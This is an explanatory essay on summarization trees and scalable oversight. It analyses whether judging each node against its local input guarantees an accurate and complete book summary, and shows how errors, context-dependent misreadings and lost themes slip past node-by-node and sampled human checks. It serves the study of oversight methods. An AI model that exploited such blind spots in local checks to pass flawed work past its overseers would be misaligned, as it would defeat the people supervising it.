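# Whether judging each node of a summarization tree adds up to judging the whole summary

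## How a summarization tree works and what its judges see

A summarization tree is a procedure for summarizing a long text in stages. A program cuts the text into chunks, and a language model summarizes each one. The model then summarizes those summaries in groups, and repeats this with the results until a single summary of the whole text remains. Researchers in AI safety care about the procedure because a person can check any one step without having read the whole text. They read the step's input and decide whether the output summarizes it well. If these checks are enough to establish that the final summary is good, people can supervise the summarization of a text that none of them has read in full.

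The AI company OpenAI ran the first large trial of the idea. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. They were mainly interested in supervision. To train a model on any task, developers need a signal that separates better outputs from worse ones. In a video game, the score is that signal. For much other work, people have to provide it by writing examples for the model to copy or choosing between two of its attempts. This stops being practical when a proper judgment takes too much time or expertise, as it would for a summary of an entire subfield of science. Developers can fall back on something easier to measure, such as how often the summary's words relate to the topic, but a model trained hard on that measure may score very well on it without getting better at the task. Researchers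 call the problem of supplying a good signal for such tasks *scalable oversight*.

OpenAI's 2021 announcement of the project, *Summarizing books with human feedback*, presents book summaries as a test of methods meant for later, more capable systems whose output people will struggle to evaluate. Books suit this purpose because judging a summary of one is slow but possible, so a person can always read the book and check how well a faster method worked.

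### From chunks to root

Each *node* in the tree is one summarizing step, with its inputs and output. A *leaf* is a node whose input is original book text. In the OpenAI project, a program used a fixed rule to split the book into chunks of about 600 tokens, cutting at paragraph breaks or similar gaps where it could. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process; 600 tokens are roughly 450 English words.) The model summarized each chunk in at most 128 tokens.

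The program then joined 10 to 13 leaf summaries end to end, and the same model summarized the result in at most 192 tokens. That step is a node at *height* 1. A node's height is the number of levels it sits above the leaves, which have height 0 and are the only nodes where the model works from the book's own text. The summaries that go into a node are its *child summaries*. At height 2 the program joined up to eight summaries from height 1, and so on up to the *root*, the last node, whose output is the summary of the whole book. An average book produced about 200 leaves and about 20 nodes at height 1, which implies about three nodes at height 2 and, usually, a root at height 3.

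Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* lists the sizes for a smaller tree, built from *Romeo and Juliet*. The model condensed the play's 25,433 words into 72 leaf summaries totaling 5,809 words, then into 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and then into one summary of 116 words. Compression is mild at the leaves, with about 80 words for every 350 in the play. The root summary has one word for every 219 in the play, and the model wrote it from the 692 words of its own earlier summaries.

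A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to understand alone, so the program also gave each node its *previous context*, which consists of summaries of earlier parts of the book from the same level of the tree. A node that summarizes pages 5 and 6 receives the text of those pages and the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so when the earlier summaries didn't fit, the program dropped the oldest. Wu and colleagues also tried supplying the original text of earlier passages, but this worked less well because the model had too little room to use it. A node receives nothing from later in the book.

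### What the labelers judged

The project trained its labelers and paid them by the hour. Given a node's input, they either wrote a summary for the model to imitate or picked the better of two summaries the model had written. They also gave ratings from 1 to 7. A second model, trained to predict the labelers' choices, then supplied the reward used to train the summarizer further.

The labelers' guidelines had three primary criteria and a fourth that mattered mostly at the upper levels. *Coverage* means that everything in the summary is important and nothing more important is missing. *Accuracy*, which other writers call faithfulness, means that the text supports everything in the summary. *Coherence* means that the summary is clear and logical on its own. *Abstraction* means describing larger arcs and themes where possible, instead of listing one event after another. Labelers applied all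 four criteria relative to length, asking how well a 100-token summary used its 100 tokens. Where the passage left a reader unsure of something, the guidelines called for a bracketed mark of doubt, such as "[maybe]".

A judge can assess a summary's coherence without reading the book. Assessing coverage and accuracy requires comparing the summary with some text, and the judgment depends heavily on which text that is.

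The project required labelers to judge a summary only against the node's direct input, not against the part of the book that input covered. At a leaf, the two are the same. One level up, the input covers 10 to 13 chunks, or 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of the novel, but the labeler reads at most about 1,700 tokens of summary in their place. At the root, the input is a handful of short summaries covering the whole book, which averages over 100,000 words in the training set.

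Suppose a leaf summary names the wrong character as a thief. A labeler at height 1 who follows the rule gives full marks for accuracy to a summary that repeats the mistake, and should mark down one that names the right thief, because nothing in the input supports the correction.

In training, the reward for each node also depended only on that node's output, so the model was not penalized for a leaf summary that caused trouble three levels up. Wu and colleagues would have liked labelers to consult the book at any node, but they chose the simpler rule because the models had short context and access to the book would have added complexity.

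*Local judging* means rating a node's output only against the inputs that node received. *Whole-book judging* means rating the root summary against the book, which only someone who has read the book can do. The project used whole-book judging as a final test on 40 popular books from 2020, and the model's summaries scored well below human ones on average.

### The cost of a judgment

Local judging was attractive because it took far less time. A labeler needed over 12 hours on average to read a full book and more than another hour to write a summary of it. At a leaf, a labeler read the passage in about 2.5 minutes and then needed 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 to compare two. Across the tree, writing one summary generally took 10 to 15 minutes in all, and so did a set of three comparisons. Wu and colleagues put the labor of summarizing a whole book at more than 50 times that of a single-node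 task. They estimated that the labor behind 100,000 written summaries and comparisons of single nodes would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 distinct books.

This saves time on each judgment but not on a whole tree. Reading the passages at 200 leaves takes more than eight hours at 2.5 minutes each. Making one comparison at every leaf brings the total to more than thirteen hours, not counting the upper levels. On these figures, checking every node of a single tree takes at least as much human time as reading the book.

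The tree divides the work into small pieces that different people can do separately, and a longer book makes more pieces without making any of them bigger. For training, a sample of the pieces may be enough. The project's labelers never had to cover whole trees, and for much of the project they worked only on nodes from the opening parts of books. OpenAI also considered it an advantage that a person can trace an event in the final summary back to the passage it came from.

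### Where the idea came from

The project draws on three proposals from 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI system and combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems trained on easier tasks help a person evaluate a system trained on a harder one. In one of its examples, the person judges a machine-written fantasy novel with the help of a plot summary. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and reveal small parts of any material too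 large for the judge to take in.

The book project borrowed most directly from the first two. Wu and colleagues described it as a version of iterated amplification in which a fixed rule splits the task. It also counts as recursive reward modeling if we treat the lower summaries as help for the person judging the higher ones.

Judging a summarization tree node by node is one form of *factored oversight*, which means supervising a large piece of work by having judges with limited context check its parts. The research organization Ought (2020) did this with arguments. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it, and backed the claim with subclaims and quotations. Other participants, who had not read the review, each judged a single step of the argument without seeing the other steps. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. In debate, by contrast, one judge usually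 sees the entire exchange before deciding.

Unlike the models of 2021, a current model can take in a whole novel at once, so nobody needs a tree just to summarize one. But a careful reader still needs about twelve hours for a long novel, and AI systems now produce far more material than anyone could read. Researchers are also still working on the 2018 proposals. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines how training through debate might support a case that an AI research agent inside an AI company will not sabotage the work, and lists the problems that must be solved first. The inference from good parts to a good whole therefore deserves study apart from the system that first used it.

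### The inference

If every node in a tree passes, a labeler has read the input at each node and found the output to be an accurate summary of it with good coverage. What do we then know about the root summary as a summary of the book?

Assuming perfect judges is generous. Labelers in the OpenAI project compared and scored summaries without certifying them, worked on a sample of nodes, and agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. But careless or inconsistent judging is a problem for any method of supervision. If the root summary can still be bad when the judges are perfect, the problem is the inference from good nodes to a good whole, and better labelers will not fix it.

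Leike and colleagues suggested that an argument similar to mathematical induction could show a whole hierarchy of AI systems to be aligned, meaning that the systems act as their users intend. Induction proves that a claim holds at every step by showing that it holds at the first step and carries over from each step to the next. The argument for AI systems would require that each round of training succeeds and that errors do not build up without limit from one level to the next. They called it an important open question whether errors do build up this way.

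A summarization tree suits such an argument. The leaves are the first step, because there the labeler has the text being summarized. The rest of the argument works only if the property that labelers certify in a summary of the book also holds for a summary of that summary. Accuracy seems to meet this condition, because if the book supports the child summaries and they support the node's output, it seems the book must support the output too. Coverage seems less likely to meet it, because an event's importance depends on what else there is to report, and a labeler halfway up the tree can compare the event with only part of the book.

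## When accuracy at every node guarantees accuracy at the root

For accuracy, the case for local judging can be made as a short proof, which needs one exact definition. A text x *supports* a text y when every claim in y follows from x. Summarization researchers already use something close to this. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, describes the idea that a summary is factually consistent when its source document entails it. A claim that is merely likely given the source isn't entailed by it. A passage in which a man leaves a dark house at midnight with a heavy bag supports "a man leaves the house at midnight" but not "a burglar leaves the house", even if most readers would guess that he is a burglar.

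### The proof

Each node covers a stretch of the book. A leaf covers the chunk that the model summarized, and a higher node covers all the chunks that feed into it, in order. The aim is to show that, at every node, this stretch supports the node's output.

A leaf summary needs no further proof, because the labeler compared it with the chunk and found that the chunk supports it.

Suppose a node at height 1 has ten leaves below it. Each chunk supports its own summary, so the ten chunks together support the text that the program makes by joining the ten summaries. The labeler at this node found that the joined text supports the node's output, so the ten chunks support the output too. The same reasoning applies at each height up to the root. The stretch beneath the root is the whole book, so the book supports the root summary.

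Previous context complicates the induction slightly, because a node's output may contain a claim from that context rather than from the node's own chunks. But the program has to write each summary before another node can read it, so we can run the induction in the order of writing and replace "the stretch beneath the node" with "the book up to the end of that stretch". The conclusion about the root is the same.

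*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets the same standard for the step-by-step reasoning of language models. It calls a chain of claims "hard-sound" if the material before each new claim entails it with certainty, taking the starting material as given. In a summarization tree, the starting material is the book.

### What the proof assumes

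The argument uses five premises:

1. Support is transitive. If x supports y and y supports z, then x supports z.
2. The book as a whole bears out what each passage conveys when read alone.
3. Names and pronouns keep their reference when the program joins summaries.
4. Someone checks every node.
5. Every check is exact, so that a labeler passes a node only if the input supports everything in the output.

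Entailment is transitive. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) uses this property to label test items for language models, since the labels for two linked sentence pairs can determine the label for the pair made of the first and last sentences. But transitivity holds only for strict support. You et al. give the example of Sarah, who puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. They suggest that a model might give a probability of 0.85 that she is going for an evening run. A labeler could reasonably accept "Sarah goes for an evening run". At the next node this might become "Sarah runs in the evenings", and at the node above, "Sarah is a keen runner". Each change looks small, yet the original passage doesn't support the last claim. If four links each hold independently with probability 0.85, the whole chain holds with probability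 0.52.

Practical grading schemes allow this kind of slack. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false claims in summaries of novels, counts a summary as free of false claims if it scores at least 3 out of 5 for consistency. The bracketed "[maybe]" in the OpenAI guidelines is a partial defense. A summary that marks a guess as a guess can still be fully supported by its input, as long as every node above it keeps the mark.

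In formal logic the second premise would hold automatically, because adding sentences to a set of premises never cancels what already followed from them. But in a story, a later chapter can reveal that an earlier one was a lie. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) rechecks claims against the full text because the text around a passage can change the verdict. As for names and pronouns, the OpenAI guidelines asked for pronouns that a naive reader could resolve, but a pronoun that is clear in one summary may be unclear when ten summaries are read in a row. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for mathematical research in which a verifier reads each assembled proof as a whole, partly because definitions can change between sections that look fine separately.

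The proof does not guarantee coverage, because none of its premises concerns it. A blank summary contains no claims, so any input supports it, and a tree of 224 blank summaries would pass every accuracy check. *Grading the Graders* (2026) raises the same problem for computer-checked proofs, where the checker confirms each step but a language model decides which cases the steps cover. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) train a summarizer with separate rewards for staying grounded in its immediate input and for keeping what later tasks will need.

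### When the judges are nearly always right

Suppose each step in a checked tree keeps a claim accurate with probability 0.98. This is roughly the rate if the model distorts one claim in ten and judges catch four out of five distortions. In a tree of height 3, a claim in the root summary has passed through four nodes, so it is accurate with probability 0.98⁴, or about 0.92. If the root summary contains ten such claims and each goes wrong independently, all ten are accurate with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45, so the summary is more likely than not to contain at least one false claim. For all ten to be accurate 95% of the time, each step could distort only about one claim in 780.

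The independence assumption is convenient but probably false. A model that has mixed up two characters will tend to get several claims wrong in the same summary, so more summaries will have no errors and others will have many. The expected number of false claims is still about 0.8 in ten.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) argues for merging passages in a tree because every merge risks inventing or losing information. If a model merges chunks one after another, it may rewrite the earliest chunk almost as many times as there are chunks. In a tree, the number of rewrites grows only with the logarithm of the number of chunks. If each rewrite had a 0.98 chance of keeping a claim accurate, a claim rewritten 200 times would stay accurate less than 2% of the time.

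Without checks, a model's accuracy per step can be much lower than 0.98. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, used Llama 3.1 70B to summarize a novel in stages and then compared each claim in the final summary with the book. They found that 59.1% of the claims were correct, 27.3% contradicted the book at least in part, and the rest included material that wasn't in it. If the loss of accuracy were spread evenly over four steps, accuracy would be about 0.88 per step. But this was only one book, and a summary that the same model wrote in a single pass was about as accurate, at 60.0%, so merging can't explain all the errors.

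### How exact real checks are

A labeler who passes a node for accuracy affirms that every sentence in it is accurate. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, apply the equivalent rule to step-by-step reasoning. Each step scores 1 if the evidence and the earlier steps support it and 0 if they don't. The score for the whole chain is the product of the step scores, so a single unsupported step gives the chain a 0.

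People don't seem to grade summaries this way. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compared human verdicts on whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five language models. If people applied the strict rule, their verdicts would follow the worst sentence verdict in each summary. On two of the four datasets, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the worst one for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

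Zhang and colleagues also found that all five models objected to at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had approved, depending on the dataset. An annotator reread a sample of 78 disputed sentences against the source and agreed with the models on 61. A leaf summary of 128 tokens has room for about five sentences, so it can easily contain one false sentence and four good ones.

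Some claims have no exact verdict. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, each pairing a document with a statement it may or may not support. Although they had already filtered out statements too vague to check, they found 6.7% of the examples mislabeled and another 9.1% ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the right answer depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

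AI judges can do some of this checking. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models judged whether claims had support, and they agreed with two human annotators between 80% and 95% of the time. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish rejecting a good node, which wastes labor, from passing a bad one, which breaks the guarantee. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that one annotator had identified, and GPT-5.2 missed one, so a miss rate of about 2% looks achievable for single claims. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the other annotator mostly by being stricter, flagging 12 claims that the annotator had accepted.

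Wrong rejections add up as well. If judges reject 2% of good nodes by mistake, a flawless tree of 224 nodes passes every check only about 1% of the time. *LongNovel* tests a similar method, which cuts a summary into short segments, compares each with matching passages from the novel, and accepts the summary only if every segment passes. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, this method lowered DeepSeek-v3's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on good and bad summaries) from 0.68 to 0.51, about what guessing would give. GPT-5.2, the better judge to begin with, improved slightly, from 0.81 to 0.83. *LongNovel* attributes the difference to errors that accumulate over many separate judgments.

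An overseer who requires every node to pass will therefore have to get second opinions on many rejected nodes, and each second opinion gives a bad node another chance to pass.

### Checking a sample of the nodes

Checking every node of a tree takes at least as long as reading the book, so in practice people will check a sample. Suppose a tree has 224 nodes, roughly the average in the OpenAI project, and exactly one is bad. Labelers who check 30 nodes at random will include the bad one about 13% of the time. To include it 95% of the time, they would have to check 213.

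A sample is more likely to catch an error when errors are common. If ten of the 224 nodes are bad, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 77% of the time, but on average it will include only 1.3 of the ten. Sampling can reveal that a model makes too many mistakes, which is useful for training, but it can't show that a particular tree is free of them.

The sampling method also matters. In the last phase of the OpenAI project, Wu and colleagues picked a level of the tree at random, then a node at that level. With four levels and 200 leaves, each draw has a one in four chance of picking the root and a one in 800 chance of picking any given leaf. Thirty draws would almost certainly include the root, but would include one particular bad leaf only about 4% of the time. Wu and colleagues were collecting training data, and a plain random draw would have given them very few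 upper nodes. An audit that used the same scheme would check mostly upper nodes, which are furthest from the book.

### How a false claim passes with full marks

A leaf summary that names the wrong thief can affect every summary above it. Suppose Edmund takes his aunt's necklace while his brother Robert looks on, but the model writes "Robert steals the necklace" in the leaf summary, and the labeler misses the mistake. At height 1, the model writes that Robert steals his aunt's necklace and leaves for London. The height 2 summary describes Robert as on the run after a theft, and the root summary describes him as a young thief who comes to regret his crime.

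The labelers at the three upper nodes were right to approve, so this tree has the same record of approvals as an accurate tree would.

The false claim went through four checks, but only the first could have caught it, because each check can catch only mistakes made at its own node. This is why the proof needs every check to be exact. Adding levels to the tree creates more places for errors to enter, and the extra checks don't catch errors from lower levels.

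You et al. call this a propagated error and illustrate it with an algebra problem. A model miscopies a fraction, then makes an arithmetic error, and arrives at 5x = 9x − 20. It correctly derives x = 5 from that equation, but the solution to the original problem is 14.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark that labels reasoning about sound recordings step by step, marks a step as correct if it only restates an earlier error and as incorrect if it draws a further conclusion from that error. By that rule, a parent summary would be correct if it repeated "Robert steals the necklace" but incorrect if it added that he flees the law as a result. A labeler who sees only the node's input can't apply this rule, because it requires knowing that the input is false.

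A labeler higher in the tree will sometimes see a sign of the error. If a later leaf correctly reports that the police arrest Edmund for the theft, the two contradictory summaries may end up in the same input. But the labeler can't tell from that input which is right, and strict logic doesn't help, since contradictory premises entail anything. Wu and colleagues thought that access to the original text would help labelers with such inputs. Previous context may also keep the contradiction from appearing. The model reads "Robert steals the necklace" before it summarizes the later chapter, and if that chapter refers to the thief only as "he", the model may write that the police arrest Robert.

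### Why many errors never reach the root

Most leaf errors probably don't affect the root summary, because most of what is in the leaves never reaches it. The OpenAI project aimed for each node to compress its input by a factor of five to ten. At full length, 200 leaf summaries total 25,600 tokens, while the root summary could have at most 384, or 1.5% of that. A mistake about the color of a coat or the order of two visits is unlikely to get past height 1. A tree can have dozens of bad leaves and still produce an accurate root summary, so accuracy at the root doesn't require every node to be approved.

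An error can also disappear when a higher-level summary describes the same event more generally. For example, "a theft divides the two brothers" is true in the root summary even if the leaf summary has the wrong brother as the thief.

Chu and colleagues found something similar in a study of language models' answers to 2,598 questions requiring several steps of reasoning. In 371 of the answers, at least one step lacked support, although the reasoning addressed the question and the answer followed from the steps as written. At most 199 of those answers were wrong, so at least 172 were right despite the unsupported steps.

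Errors that look important are the most likely to survive, because each node above the leaves is supposed to keep what matters most and the model has only summaries to judge by. A false report of a main character's death is more likely to be kept than a true report about dinner. A distortion may even make a claim more likely to survive. If a leaf summary turns a quarrel into a murder, the model has more reason to mention it at the next level.

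Confusion between characters came first among the problems that labelers in the OpenAI project listed in the model's book summaries. The model credited actions and events to the wrong people. Plot summaries consist largely of who did what, so compression does little to protect against these mistakes.

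## Passages whose meaning depends on the rest of the book

The labeler who approved "Robert steals the necklace" made a mistake, because Edmund takes it in the passage. But a leaf summary can also match its passage and still be wrong about the book. Even a perfect labeler approves such a summary, and the nodes above are then built on it as if it were true.

### Elizabeth's hand

Wu and colleagues report a case from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks the heroine, Elizabeth Bennet, for her hand. The wider chapter makes it clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the leaf's passage does not, and the model wrote that he was proposing marriage.

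Wu and colleagues don't identify the scene, but at least two in the novel fit. At a party in chapter 6, Mr. Darcy requests "the honour of her hand" and Elizabeth turns him down. At a ball in chapter 18, he makes an "application for her hand" and she accepts before thinking about it. Austen mentions dancing within a sentence or two of both requests, so if either is the source, a close reader of the chunk could have caught the error. If the chunk didn't mention dancing, the reader would have no reason to suspect an error, because asking for a woman's hand in a novel usually means proposing marriage.

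An error like this could easily reach the root. Darcy first proposes to Elizabeth in chapter 34, and she refuses him. If the leaf summary for chapter 18 has her accepting a proposal, that event looks too important to leave out of the summaries above it, and the root summary could describe the couple as engaged at a point when Elizabeth still dislikes Darcy.

### Why more text can overturn a good reading

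A labeler who approves "her hand in marriage" based on such a chunk is reasoning sensibly. Logicians call such reasoning *defeasible*, or non-monotonic. Hunter (2018) explains in *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* that further information can oblige us to withdraw a conclusion we were right to draw. *Black Swan* (2024), which tests how AI systems reason about surprising videos, gives a simple example. If a door stands open and a valuable vase is missing, we infer a theft, but we withdraw that inference when we see the vase in pieces on the floor.

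*Indefeasible Semantics and Defeasible Pragmatics* distinguishes plausible conclusions from entailed ones. An entailed conclusion is true in every situation that fits the premises, while a plausible one only has to be true in the most preferred of those situations, which for a reader are usually the most normal ones. New information may rule these out, and the conclusion may be false in the most normal situations that remain. For example, "He asks for her hand" fits both a marriage proposal and an invitation to dance, and the proposal is the more normal reading until we learn that they are at a ball.

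So the best summary of a passage read on its own can be false given the rest of the book. This is how the second premise of the proof fails.

An overseer could tell labelers to approve only what the passage strictly entails, but this would rule out most summaries of fiction. *Indefeasible Semantics and Defeasible Pragmatics* treats even whom a pronoun refers to as defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it. Strictness also doesn't help when a later chapter reveals that an earlier one was a lie.

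In practice, judges need to see the text around a passage. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) asked people who had read recent novels to check claims from AI summaries and pick quotations as evidence. AI judges then checked the same claims, and they did worse with the readers' quotations than with passages retrieved by a search program. The best result came from Claude 3 Opus with the entire book. The readers had chosen the quotations for their relevance, so the judges probably lacked context, much like the participants in Ought's experiments who misread quotations from a review they hadn't seen. About half of the 205 false claims that Kim and colleagues analyzed required indirect reasoning to refute, because the book didn't contradict them outright.

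### Revelations, narrators, irony and time

Mystery writers mislead readers on purpose. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) has language models write whodunits in which an innocent character looks guilty and the clues point to the real culprit only in retrospect. The stories are meant to be solvable for a careful reader but to mislead a naive one. A labeler who sees only one chunk of such a story is in the naive reader's position, however carefully they read.

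Austen does something similar with George Wickham. He tells Elizabeth that Darcy cheated him out of a church post, and she believes him. Nineteen chapters later, Darcy explains in a letter what really happened. According to the plot outline by SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, Wickham had turned down the post, squandered his money and tried to elope with Darcy's young sister. *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) uses the term "informational revaluation" for the way later developments change the meaning of earlier details.

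Some passages mislead because the narrator is unreliable. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, assume that a narrator is reliable until the reader notices a sign to the contrary. They point out that these signs can be subtle and scattered across the text, so a single chunk may contain none.

For *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), nine writers judged AI summaries of their own unpublished stories. The narrator of one story wants a "small, normal life" and thinks the girl he has met is just like him. GPT-4 wrote that the two share a desire for a simple life, but the only evidence was the narrator's word, which the author wanted readers to doubt. All three models tested scored lower on the ten stories with unreliable narrators than on the other fifteen. Claude 2.1, for example, averaged 2.89 out of 4 on the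 ten and 3.29 on the fifteen. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 received the whole story, so access to the full text didn't solve the problem for models of that generation.

Irony depends on context too. *Pride and Prejudice* opens with the claim that everyone knows a rich single man must want a wife. A summary could repeat this as a sincere claim and match the sentence, but the chapters that follow show that the mothers of unmarried daughters are the ones who want the marriages.

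A dream misleads when the chunk ends before the dreamer wakes, which can easily happen if the program cuts at a chapter break.

Disguises can last much longer. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "A Case of Identity", Mary Sutherland tells Sherlock Holmes that she is engaged to a man named Hosmer Angel. A leaf summary that reports the engagement would match her account, but Angel is really her stepfather, James Windibank, in disguise.

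Stories told out of order are harder to summarize in chunks because a chunk may not show when its events happen. Yaa Gyasi's novel *Transcendent Kingdom* moves back and forth in time. In the best human summary that Wu and colleagues collected, the narrator's brother Nana becomes addicted to painkillers after a basketball injury and dies of an overdose when she is eleven. In one of the model's summaries, the narrator's brother "Buzz" dies of an overdose three months after their parents reach America, and then Nana also dies of an overdose.

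Subbiah and colleagues found weak evidence that chunking contributes to such errors. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which read each story whole, scored higher on the seven stories with nonlinear timelines than on the linear ones. Llama 2, which summarized the longer stories in chunks, scored slightly lower on the nonlinear ones (2.50 against 2.56), but the gap is too small to be conclusive. Llama 2 also made 15 errors about who a character was, against two for GPT-4 and one for Claude 2.1. They think chunking is the likely cause, because Llama 2 sometimes split one character into two or merged two into one. But Llama 2 was also the weakest of the three models overall.

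### What previous context can supply

Previous context can fix some of these errors. If an earlier summary mentions that Elizabeth is at a ball, the model and the labeler can both work out what Darcy is asking for. Previous context can also supply Wickham's side of the story when the model reaches Darcy's letter. This works only if the earlier summaries kept the relevant fact and the program still had room to include them.

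Previous context can't include later passages, because the model works through the book in order. It writes the leaf summary for Wickham's story in chapter 16 long before it reads the letter in chapter 35. A person reading the book would change their mind about the story after reading the letter. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark that gives language models facts one at a time, tests whether they make this kind of revision when a new fact requires it. The tree has no step for correcting a leaf summary once the model has written it, though a node higher up may receive both versions of the story and reconcile them.

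In the meantime, the error can spread to later summaries through the previous context, as it could with Robert and the necklace. If the leaf summary for chapter 16 reads "Darcy cheated Wickham", the model may describe Miss Bingley as a liar when it summarizes chapter 18, where she correctly warns Elizabeth that Wickham's story is false.

### True of the book but not of the passage

Local judging penalizes a higher node that corrects a mistake in its input, and it probably also rejects some true summaries at the leaves. Suppose the model knows how Pride and Prejudice turns out and summarizes chapter 16 as "Wickham lies to Elizabeth about Darcy." Anyone who has finished the book would prefer this to "Darcy cheated Wickham", but the passage alone doesn't support it, so a local judge would reject it. Training on such judgments teaches the model to write what a first-time reader would believe.

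Models bring in knowledge from outside the passage. Labelers in the OpenAI project noticed the model using the fact that Anakin Skywalker's daughter is Leia, which the passage didn't mention. That fact was correct, but in a summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, the model wrongly included characters who appear only in the original trilogy. When the researchers gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, including the villain's, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. Kim and colleagues found that 5.7% of the false claims they analyzed involved information from outside the book, such as a novel's place in its series.

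A labeler who sees only the passage can't tell the correct additions from the false ones, so rejecting both is the safe policy. That policy does more harm as models improve. A current model could read the whole novel before summarizing any chunk, and the better it used that context, the more often a local judge would have to reject its summaries.

### Marking doubt and resolving it later

A leaf summary doesn't have to settle what an ambiguous passage means. The model could use the bracketed marks of doubt from the OpenAI guidelines, writing that Darcy asks for Elizabeth's hand "[maybe in marriage]", and resolve the doubt at a parent node. When a claim has a source in the text, naming the source works even better, because "Wickham tells Elizabeth that Darcy cheated him" stays true whatever Darcy's letter later reveals.

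But the model can mark a claim as uncertain only if it notices the uncertainty. A reader who takes "hand" to mean marriage doesn't doubt that reading, and when a character lies well, the passage contains no sign of the lie. The model could mark every sentence, but then the model writing the parent summary couldn't use the marks to tell which claims are shaky, and the marks would take up space in an already short summary.

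Even a well-placed mark of uncertainty needs other information to resolve it. Suppose a telephone record in a murder mystery shows that someone shot Mr. Vane at 9:30. The housekeeper tells the police that Dr. Marsh left the house at 9. The leaf summary reads: "Someone shoots Vane at 9:30. Dr. Marsh left at 9 [maybe; the housekeeper went by the hall clock]." Some pages later, during a family quarrel about Vane's will, a repairman remarks that the hall clock has run an hour slow since the spring.

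If the second leaf summary includes the slow clock, the two leaf summaries together show that the doctor's alibi is false. The clock showed nine when the time was ten, so Marsh was still in the house when Vane died. At the parent node, the model can remove the mark and say that the alibi is false, and the labeler can confirm this from the two summaries without opening the book.

Now suppose the second leaf summary reports the quarrel and leaves out the clock. The labeler passes it, because everything in it is accurate and the repairman's remark looks like small talk. The parent node's input then includes a doubtful claim but nothing to resolve the doubt. If the judges are perfect, the claim either keeps its bracketed mark of doubt or is cut, so the root summary hedges or omits something the book settles. If they aren't, a node that is short of space may drop the mark, and the root summary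 then presents the murderer's alibi as fact.

Many mysteries are easier to summarize than this one because the detective explains everything at the end. The leaf summary of that explanation can give the solution by itself, even if every earlier leaf summary left out the clue. The risk is greatest when readers must connect the clue to the claim themselves.

Decisive clues often look unimportant when they first appear. Holmes exposes Windibank partly through the "trivial but characteristic defects" of his typewriter, in a scene reproduced in *WHODUNIT* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can name the culprit. In *Narrative World Model*, Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026) warn that running summaries discard details that later become critical to the plot. They built a system that stores facts about a story, such as who knows what and when each event happened, and tested it on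 176 questions that each required evidence from at least two chapters. A language model answered 89.8% of the questions correctly when the system searched its store for relevant material, and 35.8% when the system supplied a limited digest of the stored facts without searching. A model writing a leaf summary has to choose what to keep without seeing the later chapters, which may make a minor detail important.

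## Why importance judged locally differs from importance in the book

A leaf summary can omit the slow clock because nothing in the passage indicates that the clock will matter. A tree can also lose something whose importance doesn't depend on a later revelation, if it appears in small amounts throughout the book.

Whether an event belongs in a summary depends on how much it matters compared with the rest of the text being summarized. A quarrel may be the main event of a quiet chapter and still not deserve a mention in a summary of the novel. This does little harm, because a higher node can drop the quarrel. But if something is minor in every chapter and important in the book, the chapter summaries leave it out, and no higher node can put it back.

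### A theme that every chapter drops

Suppose a novel has ten chapters. Each chapter contains three events, with importance weights of 5, 4 and 3, and one trace of a theme, such as a cold glance or a sharp remark, with a weight of 2. Each summary, whether of a chapter or of the book, has room for three items.

At each chapter node, the best summary reports the three events, for a total of 12. Replacing the smallest event with the trace would lower the total to 11, so a perfect local judge prefers the summary without the theme. The root node then receives 30 events. The best summary there reports three events of weight 5, for a total of 15. The judge at the root compares this summary with the 30 events and finds nothing missing.

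Someone who had read the book would report all ten traces, which have a total weight of 20, in a single item such as "she slowly comes to resent him". Adding two events of weight 5 gives a summary with a weight of 30, twice that of the one the tree produced. Yet all eleven judges were right about the text in front of them. If the judges are perfect, accuracy at every node ensures that the final summary is accurate, but good coverage at every node doesn't ensure that it covers the book well.

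The example still works if the weights don't add exactly, as the reader may well learn less from a tenth hint of resentment than from the first. The tree loses the theme whenever each trace is worth less than 3 and all of them together are worth more than 5. The loss is greater in longer books. With 200 such chapters, the theme has a weight of 400, and the tree's summary is still worth 15 out of a possible 410.

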